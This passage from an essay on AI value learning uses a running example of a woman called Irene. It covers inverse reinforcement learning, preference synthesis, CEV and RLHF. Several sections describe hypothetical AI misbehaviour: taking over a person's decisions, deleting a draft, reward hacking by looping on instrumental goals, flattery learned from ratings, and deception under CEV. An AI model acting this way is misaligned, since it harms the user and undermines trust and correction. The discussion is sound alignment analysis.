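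*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much an AI could learn from this kind of trial and error. It considers a person who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. In the paper's weaker model, she receives a reward after each choice, and her average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. An AI that assumes her latest choice is the best one then does almost as well, with a total loss at most one unit greater than hers. But under this model, no method is guaranteed to learn how strongly she prefers one option to another. That guarantee requires a stronger assumption about how her choices depend on her estimates of reward, and how those estimates improve.

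When Irene's hour with her son clashes with the tenants' meeting, the AI has to know how strongly she wants each. The argument from evidence also favours *tested* desires, whatever their size. It supports the ideal of a woman who has lived in two communes much more than it supports a modest but untried want, such as moving to the coast.

The argument from autonomy is that Irene should run her own life. A narrow assistant can find a babysitter for Thursday and leave her to decide whether to attend the meeting, whereas a system with a theory of her deepest values might decide for her. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) explains that an AI trying to maximize what an irrational person values has an incentive to take over her decisions, since she will make some of them badly. The paper adds that its mathematics doesn't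 yet capture ideas like self-determination.

A system that maximises Irene's modest wants has the same incentive, though. It could take over her evenings because she wastes them. A rule that lets her decisions stand protects her from this, and it covers large decisions as well as small ones. If she asks for help founding a commune, respect for her autonomy is a reason to help.

A stronger reason to start with near goals is that the user can correct the AI's mistakes. In another Arbital essay, Christiano calls an AI "act-based" if it takes the action its user would most approve of, would tell it to take, or would prefer it to take. He expects such systems to tolerate errors, because an AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that its user would not approve of being killed. If its understanding of her is even roughly right, it will ask her what to do and avoid manipulating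 her, and she can correct its remaining mistakes.

An act-based AI also treats an instruction as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. In Arbital's example, a user says "paint all the cars pink", and the AI considers both whether a step helps get the cars pink and whether it has a huge side effect. An ambitious learner with a slightly wrong idea of her final goal has less reason to listen when she objects, because it may treat the objection as one of her mistakes.

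But Irene can only correct what she notices. She might approve forty sensible steps, one at a time, and end up with a comfortable life that leaves no time for the tenants' meetings she meant to attend.

### How an AI infers wants from choices

A narrow learner still has to work out what Irene wants. It usually relies on the same noisy-choice formula that Jeon and colleagues used, which is simpler when each option is a single action:

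P(a) ∝ exp(β · U(a))

Here U(a) is the utility of action a, meaning how much she values it, and β is her reliability, as before. With only two options, dividing one probability by the other gives

P(television) / P(volunteering) = exp(β · [U(television) − U(volunteering)])

Suppose Irene says that people ought to give their free evenings to others, but she spends 80 percent of hers watching television and 20 percent volunteering at a food bank. She chooses television four times as often, so β times the utility gap between the two activities must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. The size of the gap therefore depends on the β that the system assumes.

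| Assumed β | Utility of television minus utility of volunteering | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | She prefers television and usually acts on it |
| 0.5 | 2.77 | She is less reliable, so she must prefer television by more to choose it this often |
| −1 | −1.39 | She values volunteering more and reliably chooses against her values |

All three rows predict exactly the same behaviour, so watching her for another thousand evenings would not help the system choose between them.

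The difference between the top two rows matters if she is more reliable about some things than others, even though the units of utility are arbitrary. Suppose the system has learned from other choices that a swim is worth 2 units more to her than volunteering. If β is 1 on her free evenings, she would rather swim than watch television, but if β is 0.5, she would rather watch television.

The bottom row reverses her values. Someone who thinks Irene's evenings show what she cares about has assumed that β is positive. If they instead think the evenings show weakness of will, and that her stated ideal is the better guide, they have assumed that β is negative, at least when she is watching television. Much of the disagreement about ideals and wants is therefore a disagreement about β, which can't be determined from how she spends her evenings.

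### Why behaviour cannot separate values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a much more general version of this. They describe a person with two parts. The reward function R records what she values, and the planner p turns those values into behaviour, with all her biases and mistakes. Together they produce her policy π, which is what she would do in every possible situation:

p(R) = π

The AI is assumed to know a person's policy π perfectly and must infer her planner p and reward function R from it. But for any reward function, some planner produces exactly her behaviour, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs π. As Armstrong writes in *Reward learning summary*, an AI that has already learned the policy gets no further evidence from observing the person.

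The possible harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the AI does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could make.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest, so one might hope to do that here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. Several absurd explanations turn out to be very short:

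- Irene values nothing, and her planner just produces her behaviour.
- She values doing exactly what she does, and is perfectly rational about it.
- She hates doing exactly what she does, and is perfectly irrational about it.

They also show that any sensible explanation has an opposite of about the same length, made by reversing both her values and her planner. This extends the bottom row of the television table to her whole life.

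A sensible explanation of Irene probably takes a much longer program, since it has to record which of her choices are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, people changed what they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would include thousands of details like that. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer. They could be wrong, because the shortest way to predict everything Irene does may be to describe the actual wants and biases that caused her behaviour. Even then, the reversed explanation would be nearly as short, so simplicity would give only a weak reason to reject it.

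Asking Irene doesn't get around the theorem, because her answers are behaviour too. A planner could make her praise communes because she believes in them, because her friends do, or because she despises them and always says the opposite of what she thinks. So the theorem doesn't favour ideals over wants, since inferring either requires an interpreter who already has some idea of what counts as a mistake.

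Christiano reached a similar conclusion by imagining an AI with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He thinks the problem of finding a reasonable account of her wants from that table is still unsolved. Predicting her behaviour accurately lets the AI imitate her, including her mistakes. To do better than her, it needs a model of those mistakes, which he calls "the main affair".

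He also notes that simple error models work well enough in narrow domains, where people are close to rational. An AI can work out where a driver wants to go even if she misses a turning, but the same method probably wouldn't be enough for designing a city or running a company. This is a good argument for narrow learning. The theorem also applies to Irene's wish for a quiet flat, but everyone can agree that signing the wrong lease was a mistake, whereas people disagree about what would count as a mistake in designing a society.

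### Which assumptions could help

People routinely judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree in these judgments. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about likely values and reasonable behaviour, which cannot be learned from observation alone. Researchers have proposed several such assumptions that an AI could use.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) begins with a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She underestimated the work, but an AI that assumed she overvalues short-term rewards might conclude that she enjoys writing all night. It might then delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

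As a remedy, they first assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This alone doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, so they also assume either that she is close to optimal or that the AI already knows what she wants in some of the tasks. They tested both versions on simulated agents moving around a grid, including overconfident agents, short-sighted ones and some that gave in to temptation. Learning an agent's biases sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network used for learning planned imprecisely, and its errors hurt performance far more than learning the biases helped.

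A commenter on *Reward learning summary* proposed an "evolutionary prior" instead. It scores each planner by the average reward it would earn across many randomly chosen sets of values, and treats high-scoring planners as more likely to exist. A planner that always defeats its owner's goals would score very low, so β = −1 is unlikely to describe Irene in general, although she could still be weak-willed about television.

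If an AI does know someone's bias, the bias can even help it learn what she wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole with a reward on either side of it. A rational person would back away from the hole whichever reward she preferred, so her movement wouldn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers, which does reveal it.

Watching people in more varied situations solves a different problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even when the AI knows exactly how a person plans, her behaviour determines her reward function only up to a term that depends on her situation. For example, Irene would act the same if her reward function credited her in advance for reaching a good position and subtracted the same credit when she left it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*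 (2026) reports a 2022 proof that observing someone in environments that work in sufficiently different ways lets the AI apply what it has learned to new ones, even if it never identifies the full reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains however many situations the AI observes.

### When an AI mistakes means for ends

Narrow learning also has a risk, because many of the goals it learns are only means. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes the taste, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health.

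They show how badly this confusion can end in an example with three states, which we can picture as Irene's search for a flat:

- In the *common state*, she gets on with ordinary life. The reward is 0, and each attempt to leave this state succeeds with only a small probability ε.
- At the *instrumental goal*, she is viewing flats, which she dislikes. The reward is −1 each time, and the assistant can keep her there or move her on.
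- At the *terminal goal*, she moves into a good flat. The reward is a large number M, after which she returns to ordinary life.

Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An assistant that always moves on earns Irene an average of about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the assistant has wrongly learned that viewings are worth 5. It calculates that moving on earns about 1.03 per step and endless viewings earn 5, so it arranges viewings forever, and Irene gets −1 per step, the lowest average possible.

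Marklund and colleagues prove that even a very slight mixture of means and ends can cause trouble. They suppose that the learned reward is a weighted average of each state's true reward and its value, which includes the rewards it is likely to lead to later. However small the weight on value, the AI will get stuck at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and ε is small enough. This happens in their example because the best state is hard to revisit and an unpleasant but useful one is easy to repeat.

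They also show how an AI could learn such a reward. People comparing two short clips of behaviour may consider where each clip leads, but a common learning method assumes they count only the rewards inside the clip. With unlimited data and comparisons between single steps from the same starting point, the method learns each state's value in place of its reward. In the three-state example, this produces the worst outcome even when M is modest. If ε is 0.01, any M above about 1.01 is enough.

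These proofs cover one small example in which the person judges the value of each state correctly. Longer clips would produce a blend of reward and value, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of the blend to be too strict for real settings. But something similar has happened in practice. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, an AI learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human feedback. It had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

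An assistant that takes only the next step Irene would approve of is less prone to this problem, because she would eventually stop approving viewings. The danger is greatest when a system learns her subgoals, stops consulting her, and pursues them at length. A narrow learner therefore has to account for the fact that Irene's wants serve other wants, even if it never learns what they ultimately serve.

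### How far training on human ratings follows this position

Developers of language models already use a method close to what the case for concrete wants recommends. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers and choose the better one. A reward model learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer they choose, usually through the noisy-choice formula with β set to 1. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan describes how the field turned to learning rewards from feedback after finding it too hard to write objectives by hand.

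Training a model on human ratings resembles a proposal in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, where an AI estimates how a person would rate each possible action. Neither system needs a theory of the ideal world. Raters can judge the answer in front of them without settling larger questions, such as whether money should exist.

It differs from helping Irene with her own wants, partly because she is usually not the rater. Smart and colleagues quote the developers of one early model, who wrote that their procedure aligned it to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers". In Smart and colleagues' sample of papers, 91 percent named no particular group whose values the AI should follow, and 53 percent treated values as fixed. Raters also judge an answer before anyone has lived with its consequences, which can reward flattery or advice that the user later regrets. For example, an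 answer recommending a flat may win the comparison even if the person who moves there hates it.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this approach *preferentist*. The term covers four views: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI serving one person should satisfy her preferences, and that an AI serving many should satisfy their combined preferences. Most alignment methods assume at least two of these views, and they give training on ratings as an example.

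The label fits the method but doesn't determine which of Irene's desires should count. A preferentist could give great weight to her preference for a world of communes. In practice, ratings favour concrete wants because people can compare two answers about flats much more easily than they can compare two civilizations.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferentism as a general theory. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that some values may have no common scale. They still think that learning a reward function can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Irene makes such a trade when she accepts a longer walk to school in return for a quieter bedroom, but she has never had to weigh a quiet bedroom against a world without money.

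## Proposals that combine ideals and wants

Irene's ideals and her wants are both evidence about her, so an AI can use both. It could merge them into one set of values or average them like two measurements. It could also let some ideals limit how it pursues her wants, or record her reasons instead of her preferences. Irene's Thursday conflict between the tenants' meeting and the hour with her son is a useful test of all these methods.

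### Merging many small judgments

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal what a person values. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes a research agenda meant to get around that result. The AI would build a utility function for each person, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher the more the person values it.

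Armstrong's normative assumption is that people's preferences are in their mental models. When Irene pictures coming home to a silent stairwell and thinks it would be better, she compares two situations and ignores almost everything else. He calls this judgment a *partial preference*. Such judgments give the AI something besides behaviour to learn from, although better neuroscience would help it read the models.

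The AI would then build the utility function in stages:

1. Ask Irene short questions about imagined situations, in several phrasings, and record how strongly she prefers each answer.
2. Group similar answers and extend them to situations she hasn't considered.
3. Put the preferences on a common scale and weight each by its strength.
4. Combine them, by default adding up her preferences about the world and using a different rule for preferences about what kind of person to be.
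5. Adjust the weights to reflect her meta-preferences, including any about how the AI should do the combining, and combine the preferences again.

The second stage is harder than it sounds. Irene likes being with her friends, but it isn't obvious whether a very convincing virtual reality would count as being with them. Armstrong later worked on this problem directly. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes the problem as extending a concept sensibly when circumstances change, as physicists had to do with "mass" after learning about relativity.

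Irene's answers also won't fit together perfectly. Suppose she rates a quiet flat 4 points above her present one, and a flat in a self-governing building 6 points above it. When she compares those two directly, she puts the self-governing building 5 points ahead, although her other answers imply a gap of 2. Armstrong's *Toy model piece #5* treats each answer as pulling two outcomes towards the stated distance apart, and looks for the utilities that fit all the answers best. If we minimise the sum of the squared mismatches, weighting each answer equally, the best fit puts her present flat at 0, the quiet flat at 3 and the self-governing building at 7. Each of her answers then differs from the fit by 1 point.

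The rule for combining preferences can matter more than the weights. Suppose Irene has ten Thursdays to divide between her son and tenants' meetings, and she values each Thursday with her son at 6 and each meeting at 4. If the AI adds up the values, it gives all ten to her son, for a total of 60. But she may see these preferences as part of who she is, because she wants to be both a good mother and a neighbour who turns up. For preferences like these, Armstrong uses a smoothed version of the minimum, so that neither loses too much. A strict minimum would give four Thursdays to her son and six to the meetings, because each side then scores 24.

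Meta-preferences can change the weights of other preferences, but they don't automatically override them. Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* describes a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot has weak preferences about objects on the conveyor belt and a stronger meta-preference that only the bins should matter, so the meta-preference cancels the preferences about the belt. A vague wish to be more political would not cancel Irene's love for her son, because her love is stronger than the wish.

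Some meta-preferences are conditional. *Conditional meta-preferences* gives the example of wanting to stop believing in a cause if putting it into practice leads to disasters. If Irene feels that way about communes, the AI should give her ideal less weight when it learns that communes usually go badly.

By default, Armstrong doesn't strongly favour long-term preferences over short-term ones, so a wish to be thin need not outweigh a wish to eat cake. But he expects most people's meta-preferences to shift the balance towards the long term. He is also wary of futures so strange that people's moral categories no longer apply. This doesn't count against every grand ideal. He considers the world of *Star Trek* close to ours because its stories depend on familiar concepts, and a moneyless commune is much more familiar than the world of *Star Trek*.

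### Testing the method on addiction

Addiction is a hard case because the want is strong and frequent, but often unwelcome. An observer also can't identify addiction from behaviour. Armstrong's *Heroin model* points out that someone who seeks more heroin after a first dose looks formally the same as someone who gets one sock and then seeks another.

Suppose Irene smokes. Her craving has a weight of 8, and her wish to stay healthy for her son has a weight of 5. If she also wishes she didn't crave cigarettes, and this meta-preference lowers the craving's weight by 4, her wish to stay healthy outweighs the craving by 5 to 4. If it lowers the weight by only 2, the craving outweighs her wish by 6 to 5. The method therefore protects her only if she minds the addiction enough, and someone who has smoked for thirty years may no longer mind it.

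Armstrong's *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* explains such conflicts by the different rates at which rewards lose value with delay. For example, a cigarette might be worth 3 to Irene now but lose half its value for each day of delay, while a day without smoking is worth 2 and loses only 1 percent per day. A week ahead, the cigarette is worth about 0.02 to her and abstaining is worth 1.86, so she resolves not to smoke. When the day comes, the cigarette is worth 3 and abstaining is worth 2, so she smokes.

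An AI could make her values consistent in several ways:

- It could keep the values she has today. A cigarette next month is worth almost nothing to her now, so this practically deletes the craving.
- It could make both rewards fade at the same rate. A cigarette would then beat abstaining however far ahead she looked, and she would plan to smoke for life.
- It could go by how she sees her smoking. It would remove the habit if she considers it a sin, keep it at about the present level if she considers it a quirk, and reduce it slightly if she considers it an indulgence.

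Armstrong doesn't think any of these is ideal. The last one most respects Irene's view of herself, but addicts often change their minds about which description fits them.

Another test is whether Irene, once free of the craving, would approve of having lost it. Armstrong's *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* describes a procedure that could be used this way. In its example, a person wants to be slim because they expect it to bring some other benefit, such as health or status. The AI predicts how they would react to getting slim without that benefit, and to getting the benefit without slimming. It may find that they care little about slimness itself. In Irene's case, the AI would predict how she would look back on her cravings to smoke once they had gone, and she would probably be glad to have lost them.

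The result depends on which futures the AI considers. Armstrong notes that a person who tries to slim down may find it so unpleasant that they give up and learn to accept their weaknesses. In that case, he says, the AI should give their wish for discipline a low weight. By the same reasoning, if most of Irene's attempts to quit would fail, the AI might predict that she will come to accept smoking, and so help her smoke. Armstrong says the exact definition of the relevant futures is vitally important and that he hasn't settled it.

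Retrospective approval is also too easy to get, because people rarely miss a desire they no longer have. If the AI removed Irene's interest in communes, she might be just as pleased with her free evenings. But she now wants to lose her craving for cigarettes, not her interest in communes, so the test needs her approval beforehand as well as afterwards.

Sometimes she will have no settled view beforehand. Armstrong's *Humans are not agents* describes a hypothetical person who doesn't want to live past a hundred but who wants, every year, to live another year. One philosopher would persuade this person to follow the long-term preference and another would persuade them to follow the short-term one. Whichever philosopher the person meets first will convince them permanently. An AI that decides which one they meet first therefore chooses the meta-preference it is supposed to learn.

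The main objection to Armstrong's method is that it requires many choices like these, which no evidence can settle. He replies that the result only has to be adequate. A small change in the weights may change the outcome a lot, but it shouldn't turn a good outcome into a disaster. Irene could probably live with either Thursday schedule. But this reply assumes that people can recognise a disaster, which is harder when the AI is rearranging a society than when it is planning ten evenings.

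Armstrong is more worried by attempts to make a person's values perfectly consistent. He imagines a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate and creates a still more compassionate successor, who does the same, and so on. Eventually one of them values rocks as much as people and gets rid of the people to protect the mountains. His method keeps the result closer to the person's starting preferences, but it keeps the bad ones too, so a cruel person's utility function will include their cruelty.

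He also expects most people to reject any utility function an AI presents as theirs, simply because an AI worked it out. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he agrees that he sees about a 10 percent chance that the approach is possible and a 95 percent chance that some of its ideas will help other methods.

### Averaging two noisy readings

A simpler method treats Irene's ideal and her wants as two measurements of the same thing. Suppose the AI needs to know, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much she values having a say in how her building is run. Her enthusiasm for communes suggests 9, while the time and money she gives up for such things suggest 5.

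Each reading is partly wrong. The standard deviation measures how widely a reading typically scatters around the true value, and its square is the variance. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the most accurate weighted average gives each reading a weight proportional to 1 divided by its variance. With a standard deviation of 4 for the ideal and 1 for the want, the estimate is

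(9/4² + 5/1²) / (1/4² + 1/1²) = 5.5625 / 1.0625 ≈ 5.24

If w is the ideal's share of the weight, the variance of the average is 16w² + (1 − w)², which is smallest when w is 1/17, or about 6 percent. At that weight, the estimate's standard deviation is about 0.97, compared with 1 for the want alone, so including the ideal makes the estimate only slightly more accurate.

The estimate stays close to the want because we assumed that the ideal is four times as noisy. Swapping the standard deviations raises the estimate to 8.76. We can't determine which signal is noisier from the method itself, so we need evidence on how well people predict what will satisfy them. Asking Irene the same question many times isn't enough, because she might give the same wrong answer every time.

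Errors that affect both readings are a bigger problem. Suppose the AI took both in the week Irene's rent went up, and her anger at the landlord raised each by 2. Without the anger, the readings would have been 7 and 3, and the estimate would have been 3.24. If v is the true value and the readings are otherwise perfect, the average is

w(v + 2) + (1 − w)(v + 2) = v + 2

The result is 2 too high whatever w is, even if the AI trusts only the ideal or only the want. The AI needs other evidence, such as what Irene does in a calmer month.

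An error in one reading does less harm if that reading has little weight. Adding 2 to the ideal alone moves the estimate by 0.12, while adding 2 to the want alone moves it by 1.88. The best weights also change if the two readings share some of their errors. If the errors in this example have a correlation of 0.25, the ideal should get no weight.

Armstrong's robot can have a similar-looking meta-preference that subtracts each preference's standard deviation from its weight. With these numbers, the ideal would fall from 9 to 5 and the want from 5 to 4, so the ideal would still weigh more. The answers differ because the robot's rule treats the numbers as the strengths of two separate preferences, while averaging treats them as two attempts to measure one value.

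Averaging makes sense only if the ratings measure the same value. On Thursday, the AI could compare its 5.24 with a similar estimate for the hour with Irene's son and, if that came to 6, advise her to stay at home. But she might believe that everyone should live in self-governing communes and also know that she hates meetings. The 9 would then reflect how she thinks society should work and the 5 what she enjoys, so a number in between would describe neither.

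### Using ideals as limits

An ideal can also restrict how an AI pursues a goal without being the goal itself. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose that AI should aim for competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They define competence as solving the user's actual problem, judged by results and not by whether the user liked the answer, so a business plan, for example, is good if it produces a viable business.

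Kazeev and Phan reject human preferences as the main target partly because people say they want AI to be accurate and honest, but tend to prefer agreement and confidence when they rate answers. A model that learns from these ratings therefore becomes worse at what people say they value. Kazeev and Phan want developers to train for the stated aspiration and check it against something other than approval. For example, they would test accuracy with forecasting scores, and honesty by comparing a model's stated confidence with its internal probabilities.

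Their other reason is that widely shared preferences can keep harmful institutions going. In one survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe on the job was never justifiable. About nine in ten people in Iraq, Lebanon, Jordan and Egypt said that getting jobs through personal connections was common. Kazeev and Phan see such attitudes as reasonable adaptations to bad institutions, but argue that an AI that helps everyone adapt would strengthen those institutions. The answers about bribes support their case better than the answers about jobs, since people can say a practice is common and still disapprove of it.

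The limits aren't weighed against competence, so the AI may not trade a little honesty for a better result. Kazeev and Phan's main reason is that false beliefs can be good for people. Exaggerating a treatment's benefits may make a patient more likely to take it, and an assistant might tell Irene that a dull tenants' meeting was a triumph so that she keeps going. If honesty were weighed against such benefits, a large enough one would justify the lie. Because honesty is a limit, the AI can choose what to emphasise but can't say anything false. If no helpful answer satisfies the limits, it refuses.

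Kazeev and Phan respond to several objections:

- Users may abandon an honest assistant for a flattering one. They reply that AI companies already treat flattery as a defect, and that its costs may change what the market rewards. They also compromise, letting the AI write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial.
- Following people's preferences may be more democratic. They answer that majorities have supported discriminatory rules, and that in practice the preferences come from whichever raters a company paid.
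- The limits may just be Western values. They accept that their defence of them belongs to a tradition, but say that each limit can be checked against something other than what a population prefers.
- CEV already aims at an idealized version of what people want. They reply that developers can check accuracy and competence today, and that an AI following CEV might deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity would approve.
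- Regulators call for "human-centered values". They say this doesn't oblige developers to copy people's current preferences.

The reply about Western values is most convincing when applied to accuracy. Someone who rejects the rule of law can agree that a country applies its laws predictably and still ask why an AI should care. The limits are also less firm than they sound, because Kazeev and Phan's compromise over sales pitches lets commercial pressure affect how strictly developers enforce them.

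In Irene's case, the proposal forbids the AI to forge a reference for a landlord or assure her that communes always succeed, but it doesn't decide what she should do on Thursday. Kazeev and Phan leave many trade-offs open, including the one between individualism and collectivism, and want the AI to adapt to the person or culture in such cases. They turn only aspirations that most people profess about AI into limits, and communes without money are not among them.

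The same structure could include some of Irene's ideals, although Kazeev and Phan don't propose this. To respect her rule against pricing people out of their homes, the assistant could search for the quietest flat she can afford and leave out any that became vacant through an eviction. This works because her rule concerns her own conduct and leaves plenty of flats to choose from. By contrast, if the assistant treated "no money" as a limit, it would have to reject every flat in the city.

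### Learning reasons and following roles

The methods so far treat Irene's ideal as a preference, a measurement or a limit, and none of them records why she holds it. Edelman and colleagues propose keeping such reasons by using *thick models of value*, which would give values a definite structure and show how they connect. For example, such a model would show that someone wants to be healthy in order to be there for her children.

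Edelman and colleagues want such models to separate values such as love and responsibility from fads and addictions, represent things that people value together, and apply a value sensibly in new situations. The models would work somewhat like a grammar, restricting what can count as a value without dictating which values people should hold.

One approach treats values as attentional policies, which roughly means describing a value by what a person pays attention to when she makes a certain kind of choice. When Irene spends the hour with her son, she might notice whether he is talking freely and whether she is in a hurry. At a tenants' meeting, she might notice whether the quieter neighbours get to speak and whether the landlord has to listen.

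On Thursday, this would give the AI more options. If Irene mainly wants the landlord to listen, she could send a written vote and stay at home. If she values deciding things together, the AI could suggest that the tenants meet later or let people bring their children. In a similar example from the paper, an assistant learns that a user who asks about health wants "vitality and joy" rather than the longest possible life. Irene's reasons might also show that her ideal and her wants have a common source. For example, she may like communes because nobody there could raise her rent.

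Knowing the reasons won't always remove the conflict. If Irene wants to be in the room with her neighbours and also to put her son to bed, she still can't do both in the same hour. The reasons may be unreliable too. Armstrong observes that people often invent a justification for what they wanted to do anyway, and sometimes come to believe it. If Irene picked up her view of communes at nineteen and found arguments for it later, a thick model might record the arguments as the source of the view.

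The AI also has to decide which questions to ask. Edelman and colleagues point out that it could ask about infinitely many comparisons, and that to find out whether someone values integrity, it must know which comparisons involve integrity, such as truth against kindness. They use this to argue against relying on preferences alone, since even a system that only collects preferences needs some theory of value. But it also means the designers' theory partly determines what the AI can discover about Irene. If the theory classes political ideals as tribal slogans, the AI may never ask about hers properly. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

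*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes instead that an AI follow norms suited to its social role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these norms. Human professionals already work somewhat like this. For example, a letting agent must not lie about damp in a flat, whatever the client or the landlord would prefer, and doesn't need a theory of the client's ideal society to follow that rule.

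The weight of an ideal would then depend on the AI's job. As Irene's personal assistant, the AI might have a duty to tell her that the meeting clashes with her hour at home, offer to find a babysitter, and leave the decision to her. An assistant working for the tenants' association might have a duty to encourage people to attend. Neither would need to work out whether she ultimately cares more about self-government or about her son. Her personal assistant might also have duties to other people, such as not misleading the family whose flat she hopes to rent.

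Kazeev and Phan, who also reject preferences as the target, object that negotiation is only as good as the values people bring to it. If most of the parties accept bribery, they may agree on norms that allow it. Role norms also leave gaps. An AI asked to "find us somewhere better to live" still has to decide what "better" means, and a rule that it must ask Irene doesn't help with the dozens of small choices she has delegated. The negotiation may also be hard to arrange. Thirty tenants could agree on rules for a system that serves their building, but a company with a billion users would need representatives, and someone would have to choose them.

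## Do grand ideals divide people more than everyday wants do?

An AI that serves thirty tenants or a billion users has to find something they can all accept. If people mostly agree about daily life and mostly disagree about the ideal world, the AI has reason to give more weight to their everyday wants, whether or not those are the better guide to what any one person values. Stuart Armstrong argued in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* (2014) that this is the case, and saw it as a problem for Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act only where humanity's extrapolated wishes agree.

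### Why extrapolation might destroy agreement

Armstrong imagines a fundamentalist Christian, a total utilitarian (who wants the largest possible sum of welfare), a strong Marxist and an extreme libertarian. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ideology predicts little about everyday conduct. Any of the four could be polite or arrogant, and their moral systems recommend nearly the same behaviour towards the people around them.
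2. Ideology predicts more about how they vote, which charities they support and how they would use a position of power. A Marxist who gave money to a conservative party would have some explaining to do.
3. Ideology predicts most about what they would do with complete power over the universe, because neither practical limits nor other people have tempered those plans.
4. So people's values differ more the further they are from everyday life.
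5. Extrapolation relies heavily on distant values, because people's ideals largely determine who they wish they were.
6. So the more an AI extrapolates, the less agreement it will find.

He calls everyday thinking *near mode*, which is concrete and concerns what is close at hand, and calls thinking about ideal worlds *far mode*, which is abstract and concerns what is distant. He adds that nearly everyone's paradise would be hell for everyone else, and quite possibly for the person who imagined it.

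The first three steps concern how well ideology predicts what people do, while the fourth concerns how much people differ. People can differ even when ideology is a poor predictor. Suppose Irene's upstairs neighbour is a libertarian who likes loud music. Nobody could predict what either of them thinks about noise from their politics, but they still disagree about it. Armstrong partly fills this gap by claiming that different moral systems recommend similar conduct, but that claim applies better to manners than to tastes.

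His conclusion is more convincing if it is about conflict. If Irene wants a quiet flat and someone else wants a lively one, they can both get what they want by living in different buildings. Two plans for the whole world can't both go ahead, even if they differ only slightly.

### Agreement first or extrapolation first

Armstrong is no fan of CEV, but he thinks it would work better if its two steps were reversed, so that the AI first constructed the coherent volition of humanity as it is now and then extrapolated it.

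A small example shows why the order matters. Three tenants rate from 0 to 10 how much of their building's life they should run in common. They choose 4, 5 and 6. The AI counts answers as agreement if the highest and lowest are at most 3 apart. Suppose extrapolation triples everyone's distance from 5.

If the AI extrapolates first, the tenants end up at 2, 5 and 8. The spread is 6, so there is no agreement and the AI can't act. If it checks for agreement first, the spread is only 2, so it can take the middle position, 5, and extrapolate that. In this example, extrapolation leaves the position at 5.

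The result depends on the assumption that extrapolation moves people further apart. Suppose the tenants start at 2, 5 and 8, and extrapolation halves their distance from 5 because much of their disagreement came from mistakes about costs. They end up at 3.5, 5 and 6.5, a spread of 3, which is just small enough to count as agreement. An AI that checked for agreement before extrapolating would have found a spread of 6 and given up. In general, if the starting spread is s and extrapolation multiplies it by k, the tenants agree afterwards only if k · s is at most 3. Armstrong's remedy therefore helps when k is large but does harm when k is small and people start far apart.

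Checking the spread before extrapolating also makes it harder to learn from dissenters. Suppose there is a fourth tenant at 9, who knows that the basement flat is making its occupants ill and thinks the tenants should take over repairs. The AI now finds a spread of 5 and stops, unless it leaves her out. If it extrapolated first, the others might learn about the basement and move to 8, and all four would agree. An abolitionist in a slaveholding town in 1800 was in a similar position.

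It is also unclear what extrapolating the number 5 would involve. CEV corrects a person's beliefs and takes account of who she wishes she were, but a compromise between three tenants has no beliefs or wishes. A shared value may also develop in more than one direction. In his interview with AXRP, Armstrong said that an old concept sometimes has one real successor and sometimes several. The everyday idea of temperature led both to a quantity that physicists define by energy and entropy and to the study of how warmth feels. Likewise, if all the tenants want "a secure home", one could come to want to own a flat and another to want the tenants to own the building together.

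### Replies to Armstrong

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Armstrong's post that extrapolation would mostly eliminate far mode. If the AI imagined telling a Christian fundamentalist that God doesn't exist, it would predict only that he would scream at it. Yudkowsky would instead have the AI replace the man's expectations with its own, as in the glass of bleach example, and see what he would choose. Far mode would then matter only where it applies to "particular, concrete, lived-in scenarios".

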